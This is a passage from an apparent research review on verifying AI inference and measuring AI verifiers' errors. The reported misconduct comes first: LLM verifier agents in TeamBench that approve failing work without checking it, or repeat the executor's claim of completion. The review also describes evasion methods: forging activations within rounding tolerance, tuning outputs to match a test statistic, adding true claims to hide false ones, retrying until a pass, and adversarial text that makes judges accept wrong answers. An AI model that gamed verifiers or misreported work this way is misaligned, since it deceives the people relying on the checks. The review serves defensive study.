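A verifier can check an output without generating it again. In both *VeriLLM* and *DiFR*, it feeds the prompt and the finished output into the model together and obtains the logits at every position in one pass. This also prevents one early difference from making the two texts diverge. *VeriLLM* estimates that the check takes about 1% of the work of the original run. *DiFR* reports that such a pass usually processes tokens three to five times as fast as generation, which implies a higher figure of 20% to 33%.

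The first of the two methods in *DiFR*, Token-DiFR, needs only the output text and the random seed. At each position, the verifier works out which token $\hat t$ it would have chosen and measures how far the developer's token $t^*$ falls behind it:

$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*}).$$

Here $\ell$ is a token's logit, $g$ is the random number added to it, and $T$ is the temperature, which sets how much the randomness matters. If the two tokens are the same, $\delta$ is zero. If they differ only because rounding changed the order of two nearly tied tokens, $\delta$ is small, but a token from the wrong model may produce a large one. The verifier caps extreme values and averages the rest over many tokens.

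In tests on three models, more than 98% of tokens matched between honest runs. Token-DiFR detected a model quantised to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler way of saving memory, which is to store the KV cache (the model's working memory of the text) in 8-bit numbers. It needs this many because a slightly altered model often still produces the same token more than 95% of the time.

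This seriously limits the attestation of individual checks, because a fact checker that answers "pass" or "fail" may produce only one token per verdict. An auditor could pool hundreds of verdicts to establish that a service generally runs the named checker. But a developer who replaces the checker for one answer in a thousand would barely change the average.

Activations, the numbers a model computes internally, carry more information per token. The second method, Activation-DiFR, multiplies a long list of activations by a random matrix to produce a short fingerprint, which the verifier compares with its own. It detected 4-bit quantisation from two tokens. TOPLOC, an earlier scheme, records the 128 largest activations in the final layer. According to *DiFR*, TOPLOC fails to detect small changes such as quantisation when it uses its original threshold, the same for every model. It performs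 much better with thresholds fitted to each model, but it has to send more data.

The table uses AUC to show how well *DiFR*'s tests detect altered runs. AUC is 1 when a test separates honest and altered runs perfectly and 0.5 when it does no better than chance. The tests focus on thresholds that flag at most 1% of honest batches.

| Scheme | What it compares | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
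| Token-DiFR, from *DiFR* | tokens chosen with a shared seed | 4-bit model: AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens | at most 1% |
| Activation-DiFR, from *DiFR* | compressed activations | 4-bit model: AUC above 0.999 with 2 tokens; 8-bit cache, hardest case: near 0.999 at 7.25 bytes per token | at most 1% |
| TOPLOC, as tested in *DiFR* | largest final-layer activations | 8-bit cache, hardest case: near 0.999 at 32 bytes per token | at most 1% |
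| *VeriLLM* | hidden states | 99.85% of quantised models and lazy verifiers | 1.9% |

Matching activations do not prove that the model generated the text. A developer could write "pass" by hand, run the genuine fact checker over that word, and send the resulting activations, which would match. *VeriLLM* also checks that the recomputed states lead to the claimed token. Token-DiFR checks the choice of token directly.

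Setting the threshold also requires deciding which runs count as honest. For one of the three models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a different but legitimate software package produced about as much noise as the 8-bit cache. *DiFR* left that package out of the main honest group because including it would have made the 8-bit cache look acceptable. Even without it, pooling two types of GPU widened the honest range enough that Token-DiFR's simple average missed a small change in temperature. The verifier detected the change when it used the same set-up as the provider.

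A cheating provider can also tune its outputs to match the statistic a test measures. One simple test measures the average probability of the output tokens under the correct model. *DiFR* adjusted the temperature of a quantised model until this average matched the honest value, and the test then did little better than chance. Token-DiFR still detected the substitution, because the shared seed leaves the provider very little choice of tokens.

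### Checking one path, or letting two servers argue

All these methods require a verifier that can run the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a protocol for a client who cannot:

1. Someone trustworthy publishes a commitment to the correct model's weights.
2. The prover runs the model and commits to every activation.
3. The client picks a random path from an output back to the input, with one neuron (one unit of the network) in each layer.
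4. For every neuron on the path, the prover reveals its activation, the activations that feed into it and the weights that connect them. The client checks that $a_j = \phi\left(\sum_i w_{ij}a_i\right)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed function.

Two models often behave almost identically in their early layers, so checks on scattered neurons could easily miss a substitution. The client therefore follows a complete path. For Llama-2-7B, the prover took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the activations, while a full zkLLM proof took 388.3 seconds on the same machine. The client took 12.44 milliseconds to check a proof of about 3.4 MB.

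The equation in step 4 has to allow for rounding, so this protocol also needs a tolerance. Its designers tested different tolerances on a tiny three-layer network, using an optimisation method to forge activations. Judged by average deviation, none of the forgeries passed at a tolerance of 0.000067, about 2.5% passed at 0.0046, and all of them passed at 0.308. The same attack was much less successful on the chat version of Llama-2-7B, where the average deviation never fell below 0.373 over about 3.5 million paths. However, the chat version and its base model differed by only about 0.013 in the first block of layers, so a tolerance tight enough to expose a crude forgery could still be too loose to tell related models apart there.

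The designers' formal argument covers a prover who runs a different model and honestly commits to its activations. A prover who can falsify anything is harder to catch. If such a prover alters one neuron in a layer of $N$, checking a random path has only a $1/N$ chance of detecting the change. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, a 99% chance of detection would require nearly 19,000 independent paths. The designers consider the protocol suitable for audits with many queries, or for providers who face heavy penalties if caught.

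They also argue that their analysis extends to arbitrary cheating when a model has only two possible outputs, because the cheat can only flip the result. Such a result would be valuable for a checker that returns "pass" or "fail", but their own $1/N$ limit makes the claim doubtful. A developer could falsify one hidden neuron's value enough to flip the verdict, then compute everything after it correctly. Only checking a path through that neuron would reveal the change.

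The same paper offers a variant called refereed delegation, in which two competing servers run the model and the client assumes that at least one is honest. If they report different outputs, the client looks for the step where their computations first differ. It can compare their records at the halfway point, then search the first half if they differ there or the second half if they agree, repeating this until one step remains. For a computation of a billion steps, this takes about 30 rounds, and the client can check the remaining step itself. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the model's size.

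Execution noise complicates this search because two honest servers with different GPUs may disagree at the first harmless rounding difference, long before the step where a real dispute begins. Doing the arithmetic in exactly the same order on both servers avoids this problem. If the client instead accepts small differences at every step, a dishonest server may be able to combine many of them into a wrong output. A client who uses two servers also has to pay for two runs and trust that the servers do not collude.

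### Why five re-runs caught no more lies than one

If the third party generates a new answer instead of following the developer's tokens, the wording will vary even between honest runs, so the third party has to compare meanings. Alimoğlu tested this approach on an AI workflow that chained a language model, a document search and an outside tool. The language model, Claude Sonnet 5, answered questions from HotpotQA, a public dataset whose questions require combining several facts. A smaller model converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts on similar subjects.

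Alimoğlu chose a distance threshold of 0.608 using 15 questions and tested it on 15 others. The threshold accepted 44 of 45 pairs of honest answers to the same question. It also rejected 104 of 105 pairs of answers to different questions, though an answer to the wrong question is an easy fake to detect.

The check did far worse against confident false answers to the question actually asked. It caught 3 of 29 (10%) with one re-run and 2 of 29 (7%) when it used the median distance over five re-runs. One false answer reversed the order and dates of two Civil War battles, yet its distance from a correct answer was only 0.115, compared with a typical distance of 0.088 between honest re-runs. An embedding mainly reflects what a text is about, and both answers were about the same battles. "Safe to take together" and "not safe to take together" could be similarly close.

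More re-runs give a more precise estimate of the typical distance, but they do not change that distance. Suppose a false answer exceeds the threshold in 10% of single comparisons. The median of five exceeds it only if at least three of the five do, which has a probability of

$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}(0.1)^j(0.9)^{5-j} \approx 0.9\%.$$

The extra runs make it more likely that a false answer is accepted. They would help with a false answer that exceeded the threshold more than half the time, but few did. Detections fell from three to two, which is too small a drop to show that the extra runs made things worse in this experiment.

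The threshold of 0.608 was so loose because it had to suit the most variable questions. Alimoğlu therefore tried a separate threshold for each answer. The checker re-runs the question five times, measures the ten distances between those re-runs, and accepts the original answer if its median distance to them is at most

$$\mu_D + \sigma_D,$$

where $\mu_D$ and $\sigma_D$ are the mean and standard deviation of the ten distances. If the re-runs closely agree, the original answer must agree closely too.

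With five re-runs, this rule caught 19 of the 29 false answers and rejected none of the 15 honest ones. The best fixed threshold that also rejected no honest answers caught only 9, even though Alimoğlu chose it after seeing the results. So changing the threshold helped much more than adding re-runs. The number of re-runs still mattered, because with only three the new rule wrongly rejected 3 of the 15 honest answers. With so few honest answers tested, the true rate of false rejections with five re-runs could still be substantial.

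Alimoğlu also designed an attacker who knew the new rule, ran the workflow five times to estimate the threshold, and submitted the most promising of four false answers. The rule caught 11 of the 15 submitted answers. When the attacker could skip questions where its own runs clearly predicted failure, the rule caught 6 of 10. The reversed battles still passed. A more precise measure of similarity would not fully solve the problem, because an attacker can tailor false answers to any public test.

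### A tolerance that cheats could exploit

Proof-of-learning, a 2021 scheme for showing that someone had trained a model, had already faced this problem. The trainer kept a log of the training data and of intermediate versions of the model. A verifier repeated selected stretches of training and accepted the log if each result was close enough to the next saved version. The scheme needed this margin because rounding differences accumulate during training.

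In 2022 other researchers showed that a forger could use this margin to construct a convincing log for a model they had not trained. The forger could choose the intermediate versions and adjust the supposed training data until every step fell within the margin, without reproducing the real training history. The designers had set the margin by how far honest repetitions drift apart, which was a poor guide to how closely a forger could match the log.

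*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) replaces approximate matching with exact replay. The system records a fingerprint of the model's weights at every training step and replays randomly chosen steps. For a model with about 2 billion parameters, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. To prove that honest trainers always pass, Liu and Sharma treat each step as a fixed function of its inputs, so the replay must give exactly the same result. The practical version also runs a disguised checking program on the trainer's machine, and Liu and Sharma assume the trainer cannot alter or imitate it.

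## How often do AI verifiers judge wrongly?

A fact checker's verdict may be wrong even if a third party can reproduce it exactly. In tests published in 2026, verifiers passed between 0% and 77% of bad outputs. Language models that judged outputs directly mostly erred by accepting bad outputs, while programs that applied fixed rules mostly erred by rejecting good ones. Both kinds of error were concentrated in particular types of question.

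A verifier can have high overall accuracy and still have a high false-accept rate, which is the share of bad outputs that it passes. If 95 of 100 answers are good, a verifier that passes everything is 95% accurate but has a false-accept rate of 100%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring the false-accept rate separately for this reason.

### Verifiers that attested to failing work

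*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers on software and data tasks given to teams of three agents. A planner read the full requirements, an executor wrote the code from a short brief and the planner's messages, and a verifier compared the work with the requirements and recorded "pass" or "fail" in an attestation file. The verifier was told to pass only work that met every requirement. It could not run any code, so it relied on reading the files and the executor's test logs. A fixed script then tested the work, and Kim and colleagues treated its result as the truth.

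The researchers filled the three roles with every combination of three small commercial models, making 27 teams. Each team attempted three versions of each of 25 tasks, for 2,025 runs. Verifiers filed an attestation in 1,083 of these runs. In those, they approved 384 of the 778 submissions that failed the script (49.4%) and rejected 20 of the 305 that passed it (6.6%).

| Verifier | Attestations filed | False accepts | False rejects |
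|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 331 of 675 runs | 140 of 233 (60%) | 0 of 98 (0%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 199 of 675 runs | 87 of 113 (77%) | 16 of 86 (19%) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 553 of 675 runs | 157 of 432 (36%) | 4 of 121 (3%) |

GPT-5.4 mini had the lowest false-accept rate and filed just over half of the attestations, which lowers the combined rate. Weighting each model equally gives an average of 58%. The published confidence interval, 45.9% to 52.9%, is too narrow for other tasks because it treats the runs as independent, even though they all come from the same 25 tasks.

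The other 942 runs have no attestation because of timeouts, software errors or verifiers that never finished their turn. If each of these counts as a "fail" verdict on a bad submission, the false-accept rate drops to 384 of 1,720, or 22.3%. This is the lowest rate the data allow, since some of the 942 submissions may have been good. It is relevant to a relying party who refuses anything without an attestation, because that party would also refuse a bad submission whose verifier crashed. But it makes the verifiers look better at detecting bad submissions than they were, because it counts timeouts and other failed runs as detections.

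Some of the false accepts could be mistakes by the script, so Kim and colleagues repeated the calculation on tasks that had passed an audit, which required, among other things, evidence that the script would accept at least one correct solution. The false-accept rate was still 38.7%. They also asked three models to judge 285 runs. The models agreed well when they could see the script's verdict (a score of 0.74, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but hardly at all when they could not (0.07). The higher agreement came largely from copying the script's verdict, so it does not confirm that the script was right.

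The false accepts often involved little checking. Haiku tended to approve work without inspecting the evidence, and Gemini tended to repeat the executor's claim that the work was complete. Human verifiers did not clearly do better. In a small pilot, they passed all 11 submissions from human teams, but none of the 11 later passed every test. This result overstates their errors because the later tests could not fully reproduce the original software environment.

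### A safety filter and a fact checker

The two guardrails that Jin and colleagues ran inside a trusted execution environment erred in opposite directions. On ToxicChat, a public dataset, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe examples but wrongly blocked just 11% of safe ones. The published figures imply that safe examples outnumbered unsafe ones by more than three to one, so only 59% of the examples that Llama Guard 3 flagged were unsafe.

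Loki, the fact checker, was stricter. On FacTool-KBQA, a dataset of factual questions, it caught 81% of the non-factual examples but also flagged 39% of the factual ones. Its "false" verdicts were right 71% of the time and its "true" verdicts 74%. If questions about medicines were as hard as these, a checker like Loki would pass about one in five false answers and reject about two in five true ones.

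### Answer checkers that fail on a full stop

Researchers need to know the right verdicts to measure a verifier's errors, but human labels are expensive and sometimes wrong. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) avoids them by building test cases whose right verdicts are certain. Xin rewrote 4,990 correct answers to mathematics problems in ways that could not change their meaning, such as adding a full stop to ½, so a verifier that rejected a rewritten answer had certainly made a false reject. Other rewrites did change the meaning, for example by adding one to a number, and accepting any of these was certainly a false accept.

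Xin used 43 rewriting rules to collect 307,420 verdicts from four widely used checkers, which are conventional programs that compare a model's answer with a reference answer. Xin counted a rejection as an error only if that form of answer was within the checker's stated scope, and recorded crashes separately from rejections.

The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent answers. Two settings of the same program, Math-Verify, accepted 53.8% and 79.9%, and they gave different verdicts on half of the pairs. At its default setting, Math-Verify accepted ½ but rejected ½ followed by a full stop. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of its errors at this setting, partly because half of the equivalent answers tested this category. But the checker also rejected 37% of the answers in this category and none in several others. Xin does not estimate how many errors the checkers make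 in normal use, where answers may contain fewer stray full stops.

The checker that never rejected an equivalent answer had a different fault. It crashed or timed out on 12.7% of them, and it also accepted some wrong answers. It treats two numbers as equal if they differ by at most one part in 10,000. It therefore rejected every answer that was off by one when the correct number was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer from 10,000 upwards:

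$$\frac{|10{,}001 - 10{,}000|}{10{,}000} = 10^{-4}.$$

Overall, the verifier accepted 16.0% of the off-by-one answers on which it gave a verdict. This average is misleading because the rate was 0% for small numbers and 100% for large ones. The error is persistent, so a developer who knew this pattern could exploit it every time.

### Checking programs that reject everything

A language model can also write a program to check outputs. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write such programs for 222 tasks involving tool calls, simulated environments or code changes. They ran each program on hidden solutions (4,993 in all), which included valid alternatives to the expected solution, ordinary mistakes and deliberate attempts to fool the checker.

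The models' programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions, depending on the model, but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. The programs by GPT-6 Astra, the highest-scoring model, accepted 5.4% of invalid solutions and rejected 32.6% of valid ones. They also accepted 7.4% of the deliberate attacks.

Most of the false rejects came from programs that rejected every solution to a task. In a separate set of programs by GPT-6 Astra, about a third did this, and they accounted for more than 93% of the false rejects. They also make the false-accept rate look better than it is, because they never pass a bad solution. For one banking task, the program's list of permitted tools left out a read-only tool that the task allowed, so it rejected all nine valid solutions. The model had tested its program before submitting it, but never on a solution that used the missing tool.

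### Questions beyond the verifier's knowledge

A verifier that works well on one set of questions may fail on a harder one. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had one model, the prover, answer multiple-choice questions and break its argument into three to five claims. A second model, the verifier, could accept the argument, reject it or challenge a claim. They then examined the answers that the verifier accepted and the prover had not changed.

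On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, 84% to 98% of these accepted answers were right, depending on the pair of models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test that covers many academic fields, only 15.2% of the answers the weakest pair accepted were right, compared with 22.3% of those it did not accept.

The high figures on GPQA partly reflect good provers. If a prover is nearly always right, most accepted answers will be right even if the verifier rejects nothing. To separate the verifier's effect from the prover's, the last two columns of the table show how many right and wrong answers each verifier accepted. These results are approximate because they are calculated from published percentages that were rounded.

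| Test | Prover and verifier | Accepted answers that were right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 84.2% | 84% | 52% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini | 97.6% | 54% | 5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 15.2% | 23% | 33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 67% | 39% |

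Haiku accepted about half of the wrong answers even on GPQA, where its results look respectable. On the harder test it accepted fewer wrong answers, but it accepted right answers even less often. So Haiku lost the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones on hard questions, rather than becoming more lenient.

Sedoc and colleagues attribute the collapse to missing knowledge. In their view, Haiku challenges claims about subjects it partly recognises and accepts claims it cannot evaluate. This is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate missing knowledge as the cause, because the stronger pairs also had stronger provers. Even the strongest pair did badly in engineering, where 31.2% of the answers it accepted were right, compared with 55.6% of those it did not accept. This comparison covers only 25 questions.

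All of these provers argued for the answer they judged best. But a developer who wanted a wrong answer to pass could choose subjects on which the verifier has little knowledge.

The same weakness appears when the subject stays fixed and the errors become subtler. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models could detect that a legal citation did not support the claim attached to it. Models caught most of the easy errors, but their detection rates were 16 to 63 percentage points lower on hard ones. Prompting them to examine the cited page more closely improved detection but raised the false-alarm rate by 1 to 25 points.

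### Stronger judges and more convincing mistakes

Newer judges do not necessarily have lower false-accept rates, because the outputs they judge are also changing. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) asked three models, including GPT-6 Sol, whether code changes by 35 versions of a coding agent had fixed reported software faults, then compared the verdicts with recorded test results. For the same fault, the judges were more likely to accept a failed fix if it came from a more capable version. In a follow-up with eight versions of another agent, ranking the versions by capability and by false-accept rate gave almost the same order, with an average correlation of 0.94.

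This may be because better agents make more convincing mistakes, or because some of the "failed" fixes were correct and the tests were wrong. Li acknowledges that the tests are imperfect, and human reviewers have not yet examined the fixes independently. Either way, a false-accept rate measured on one model's outputs may not hold for its successor's. If the medicines developer upgraded the agent, the fact checker's old error rate would no longer be reliable evidence, even if the fact checker stayed the same.

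A strong judge can do very well on a narrow task. In *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (2026), a judge based on Claude Sonnet checked answers produced by programs that Claude models had written. It accepted 94.1% of the answers, and none of those was wrong. However, this means at most 5.9% of all the answers were wrong, so the judge had few chances to accept a wrong one.

### Which way judges lean, and which errors they share

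*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers, concludes that model-based verifiers lean towards accepting answers. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, for example, one model wrongly accepted 33.6% of bad answers and wrongly rejected 16.2% of good ones. The review also describes an exception, a specialised mathematics model that wrongly accepted only 2.0% of answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

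Models judging the same task can err in opposite directions. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests how models handle human rights, Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable answers, while ChatGPT did the reverse. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 was strict when it checked coding work against a list of requirements, often treating optional items as compulsory. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more lenient and sometimes overlooked missing steps. The three models' errors overlapped by only about 21% on coding tasks and 16% on research tasks.

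Other tests found many more shared errors than chance would produce. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges all gave the wrong verdict on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item on average. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The correlations were stronger among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies. These results are compatible with the low overlap between the three rubric checkers, because each judge can make many mistakes that the others don't while nearly all of them still get a shared set of items wrong.

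An attacker can also create errors that ordinary test questions would not reveal. *Checking the Checkers* searched each judge's likely outputs for short pieces of text that would make the judge accept a wrong answer. The search raised the false-accept rate above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. That is an upper bound on what such an attack could achieve. More realistic additions to the answer produced false-accept rates of 27.5% to 58% for judges based on Llama models, and at most 23% for those based on Qwen and Gemma.

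## What is a pass from a fallible verifier worth, and does repeating the check help?

A pass makes an output more likely to be good. How much more likely depends on the verifier's error rates and on how often the outputs were good to begin with. Suppose a share $p$ of the medicines agent's answers are good, and the fact checker passes a share $a$ of the good answers and a share $b$ of the bad ones, so that $b$ is its false-accept rate. Of all answers, a share $pa$ are good and pass, while a share $(1-p)b$ are bad and pass. The probability that a passed answer is good is therefore

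$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{pass}) = \frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}.$$

The verifiers that Kim and colleagues tested in *TeamBench* passed 93.4% of good submissions and 49.4% of bad ones. At these rates, a pass raises a 50% probability that an output is good to 65%, and a 90% probability to 94%. In the test, 28% of all attested submissions were good, compared with 43% of those that passed.

A pass always multiplies the odds that an output is good by $a/b$, about 1.9 here. A fail multiplies them by $(1-a)/(1-b)$, about 0.13, so these verifiers' fails were far more informative than their passes. A relying party who sees only attested passes doesn't get the information from the fails.

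Suppose a checker passes 93.4% of correct answers. For a pass to mean that an answer is 99% likely to be correct, the checker can accept at most about 8.5% of wrong answers if the agent is right 90% of the time, and about 0.9% if the agent is right half the time.

If $a$ and $b$ are equal, a pass is worth nothing. *RAILS* provides an example in its test of nine language models as judges of an agent's claim to have finished a job. Some cases came in pairs with the same task, fix and wording, but the work was sound in one and defective in the other. No judge passed the sound case more often than the defective one. Some judges passed no defective work, but only because they also rejected the sound work it was paired with. This is unsurprising, since nothing in the texts distinguished the two cases.

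The formula also takes $p$ as given. A developer who submits only wrong answers has $p=0$, and its passes are worthless however small $b$ is.

### Checking five claims out of forty

A long answer may contain more claims than anyone can afford to check. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate what a pass is worth when a verifier checks only some of them. Their verifier never misjudges a claim it looks at, so the only way to pass a bad document is to miss its false claims. If a document has $N$ claims, $f$ of them false, and the verifier checks $k$ at random, the document passes with probability

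$$q = \binom{N-f}{k}\bigg/\binom{N}{k}.$$

With 40 claims, 2 of them false and 5 checked, $q$ is about 76%. A document without false claims always passes, so the earlier formula applies with $a=1$ and $b=q$. If half of all documents are clean, a pass raises the probability that a document is clean only from 50% to 57%.

A developer could therefore hide false claims by adding true ones. Bańka and Chudziak simulated this with FEVEROUS, a public dataset of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported. They kept 2 unsupported claims in each bad document, checked 5 claims per document, and increased document length from 10 claims to 80. The share of bad documents that passed rose from 22% to 88%, and the probability that a passed document was clean fell from 82% to 53%. Because they built the documents to match the model's assumptions, the simulation confirms the arithmetic but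 provides little evidence about real AI-written text.

The number of checks has to grow roughly in proportion to the document's length for a pass to stay equally informative. With 2 false claims, the verifier must check 5 claims in a 10-claim document and 40 in an 80-claim one for the probability to reach 80%. For 90%, it must check 7 and 53. Length matters less if errors are common. When a fifth of the claims were unsupported at every length, the probability fell only from 82% to 76%.

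As with sampled checks of a computation, the verifier must choose the claims only after the developer has fixed the answer.

Real fact checkers misjudge individual claims as well, and their false rejections add up over several claims. Loki, the fact checker from the enclave experiments, passed about 61% of true statements and 19% of false ones. If its errors on different claims were independent, a clean document would pass five checks only $0.61^5$, or about 8%, of the time, and a 40-claim document with 2 false claims would pass about 7% of the time. So Loki would reject nearly everything, and a pass would raise the probability that a document is clean from 50% to only about 55%.

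The required probability depends on the stakes. Bańka and Chudziak show that if accepting a good output gains $V$ and accepting a bad one loses $L$, accepting is worthwhile only when the probability that the output is good is at least $L/(V+L)$. If wrong advice about the two medicines does 19 times as much harm as right advice does good, the threshold is 95%. With the *TeamBench* error rates, a pass would raise the probability to 95% only if the agent were already right about 91% of the time.

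### Asking five times

If a verifier's errors are independent and less frequent than its correct verdicts, repetition can make them rare. Suppose a fact checker passes each bad answer 20% of the time, independently on each run. A majority vote over five runs passes a bad answer only if at least three runs do:

$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}(0.2)^j(0.8)^{5-j}\approx 5.8\%.$$

If the errors are fully persistent, all five runs agree and the false-accept rate remains 20%.

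Most verifiers probably fall between these extremes. If three quarters of the false accepts were persistent, 15% of bad answers would pass every time. About 15.2% would still pass a majority vote of five checks, because repetition would remove nearly all of the random errors but none of the persistent ones.

A majority vote would make Gemini 3 Flash worse at catching bad outputs. It passed 77% of them in *TeamBench*, and a majority of five independent verdicts with that rate would pass 92%.

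For a verifier that leans towards accepting, it would be more effective to pass an output only if all five runs pass it. With the average *TeamBench* rates and independent errors, this rule would cut the false-accept rate from 49.4% to 2.9%, and a pass would raise the probability that an output is good from 50% to 96%, instead of 65%. However, the share of good outputs that pass would fall from 93% to 71%. This gain, too, disappears if the errors are persistent.

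### How far different models share their mistakes

Asking five different models seems a better way to get independent errors than asking one model five times. A formula from survey sampling measures how much independence a panel has. Let the error of each vote have variance $\sigma^2$, and let every pair of errors have correlation $r$. The average of $n$ votes then has variance $\sigma^2\,(1+(n-1)r)/n$. An average of $m$ independent votes has variance $\sigma^2/m$, so the panel is equivalent to

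$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent votes. If $r=0$, every vote counts in full, and if $r=1$, the whole panel counts as one. However large the panel, it can never be worth more than $1/r$ votes.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people was treated as correct. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member on 71.8%. A panel of nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%.

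Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. A relying party who required a unanimous pass from nine models would therefore have had far less protection than they would calculate by assuming independent errors.

The usual remedies helped little. Rewording the prompt or adding randomness left the correlation almost unchanged, and asking the judges to reason step by step increased it to 0.46. Judges from the same company shared only slightly more errors than judges from different companies, and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges also barely helped.

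Ambiguous questions may explain some of this overlap, because the dataset deliberately included items on which people disagree. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. By the same measure, ten human votes were worth about 4 to 6.

Other studies found similar or stronger overlap. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data for online shops. *RoPoLL* (2026) compared 13 judges on three collections of AI responses. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models made 568 forecasts. The last column of the table gives the formula's result for each study's average correlation.

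| Study | Votes | Average correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *RoPoLL* | 13 | 0.49 to 0.71 | 1.4 to 1.9 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

The last two rows may overstate the problem. *RoPoLL* appears to measure the correlation between the judges' scores, which also agree when the judges are right. Forecasters share some error because they face the same unpredictable events, although *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

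These figures cannot be put directly into the majority formula, because the outcome of a majority vote depends on more than the variance of an average. In the beta-binomial, a standard model of correlated votes, each bad output has its own probability of passing. If these probabilities average 20% and the votes have a correlation of 0.39, a majority of five passes about 16.5% of bad outputs. A majority of an unlimited number of such votes would still pass about 15%.

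In *SynthAVE*, a panel of judges outperformed each of its members, so two or three independent votes may still beat one. Pairs of judges from the same model family had a correlation of 0.53, against 0.34 for pairs from different families, so a new model family added more than a new prompt.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of a 15-model panel was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote could not identify which one. Choosing the best single model, however, requires questions with known answers.

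Shared mistakes matter even with a single checker if it resembles the agent it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, as with the ten judges that Hossain and colleagues tested. When one model graded another against its own answers, it marked their shared mistakes as correct and so overrated models weaker than itself. A medicines agent and a fact checker built on similar models could make the same mistake about a drug, and the checker would then pass the wrong answer.

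### When the developer does the repeating

A developer who may retry and show only a success gets the opposite effect, as in the earlier example with 20 wrong answers. If the fact checker passes a bad answer 20% of the time, independently on each run, five submissions produce at least one pass with probability

$$1-0.8^5\approx 67\%.$$

A majority vote over the same five verdicts would pass the answer 5.8% of the time. The difference comes entirely from letting the developer choose which verdict to show.

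With the *TeamBench* rates, almost every good output and 97% of bad ones would pass at least once in five attempts. A pass would then raise the probability that an output is good from 50% to only 51%. To keep the chance of a false accept over five attempts at 1%, the false-accept rate per attempt must be no higher than about 0.2%.

This simple version of the attack fails when the verifier's errors are persistent, because resubmitting the same answer produces the same verdict. The developer has to reword the answer instead.

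When an agent rewrites its answer after each fail until the checker accepts it, the checker has more chances to pass a mistake, even if the developer doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Retries are useful because some rewrites will correct the error, but a pass on the fifth attempt deserves less confidence than a pass on the first.

A relying party therefore needs to know the number of attempts, and the developer should not be the one to count them. An independent company that runs the fact checker could number the submissions for each question. It would have to recognise reworded versions of the same question and stop the developer from opening a second account. For a public guardrail, a count is of little use because the developer can make its failed attempts in private.

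### What the record should disclose

To work out what a pass is worth, a relying party needs more than the word PASSED:

- Error rates: the share of good outputs and the share of bad outputs that the verifier passes, with the number of labelled examples behind each.
- Population: the questions, the agent and the versions on which someone measured those rates.
- Attempts: how many answers to this question the verifier has judged, and with what results.
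- Abstentions: how often the verifier gives no verdict, and how the error rates treat those cases. In *TeamBench*, the false-accept rate was 49.4% or 22.3% depending on this choice.
- Coverage: how many of the output's claims the verifier checked. If several models voted, the record should also give the correlation between their errors.

A verifier cannot supply all of this from a single run, but its operator could measure most of it in advance and sign a reference to the results.

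*RAILS* has one of the more detailed verdict records, and it meets this list only in part.

| Item | What the *RAILS* record holds |
|---|---|
| Error rates | a confidence for each verdict, but no measured rates |
| Population | nothing |
| Attempts | no count, although each decision carries a fingerprint of the agreed task |
| Abstentions | "abstain" as a possible verdict and a list of excluded verifiers, but no abstention rate |
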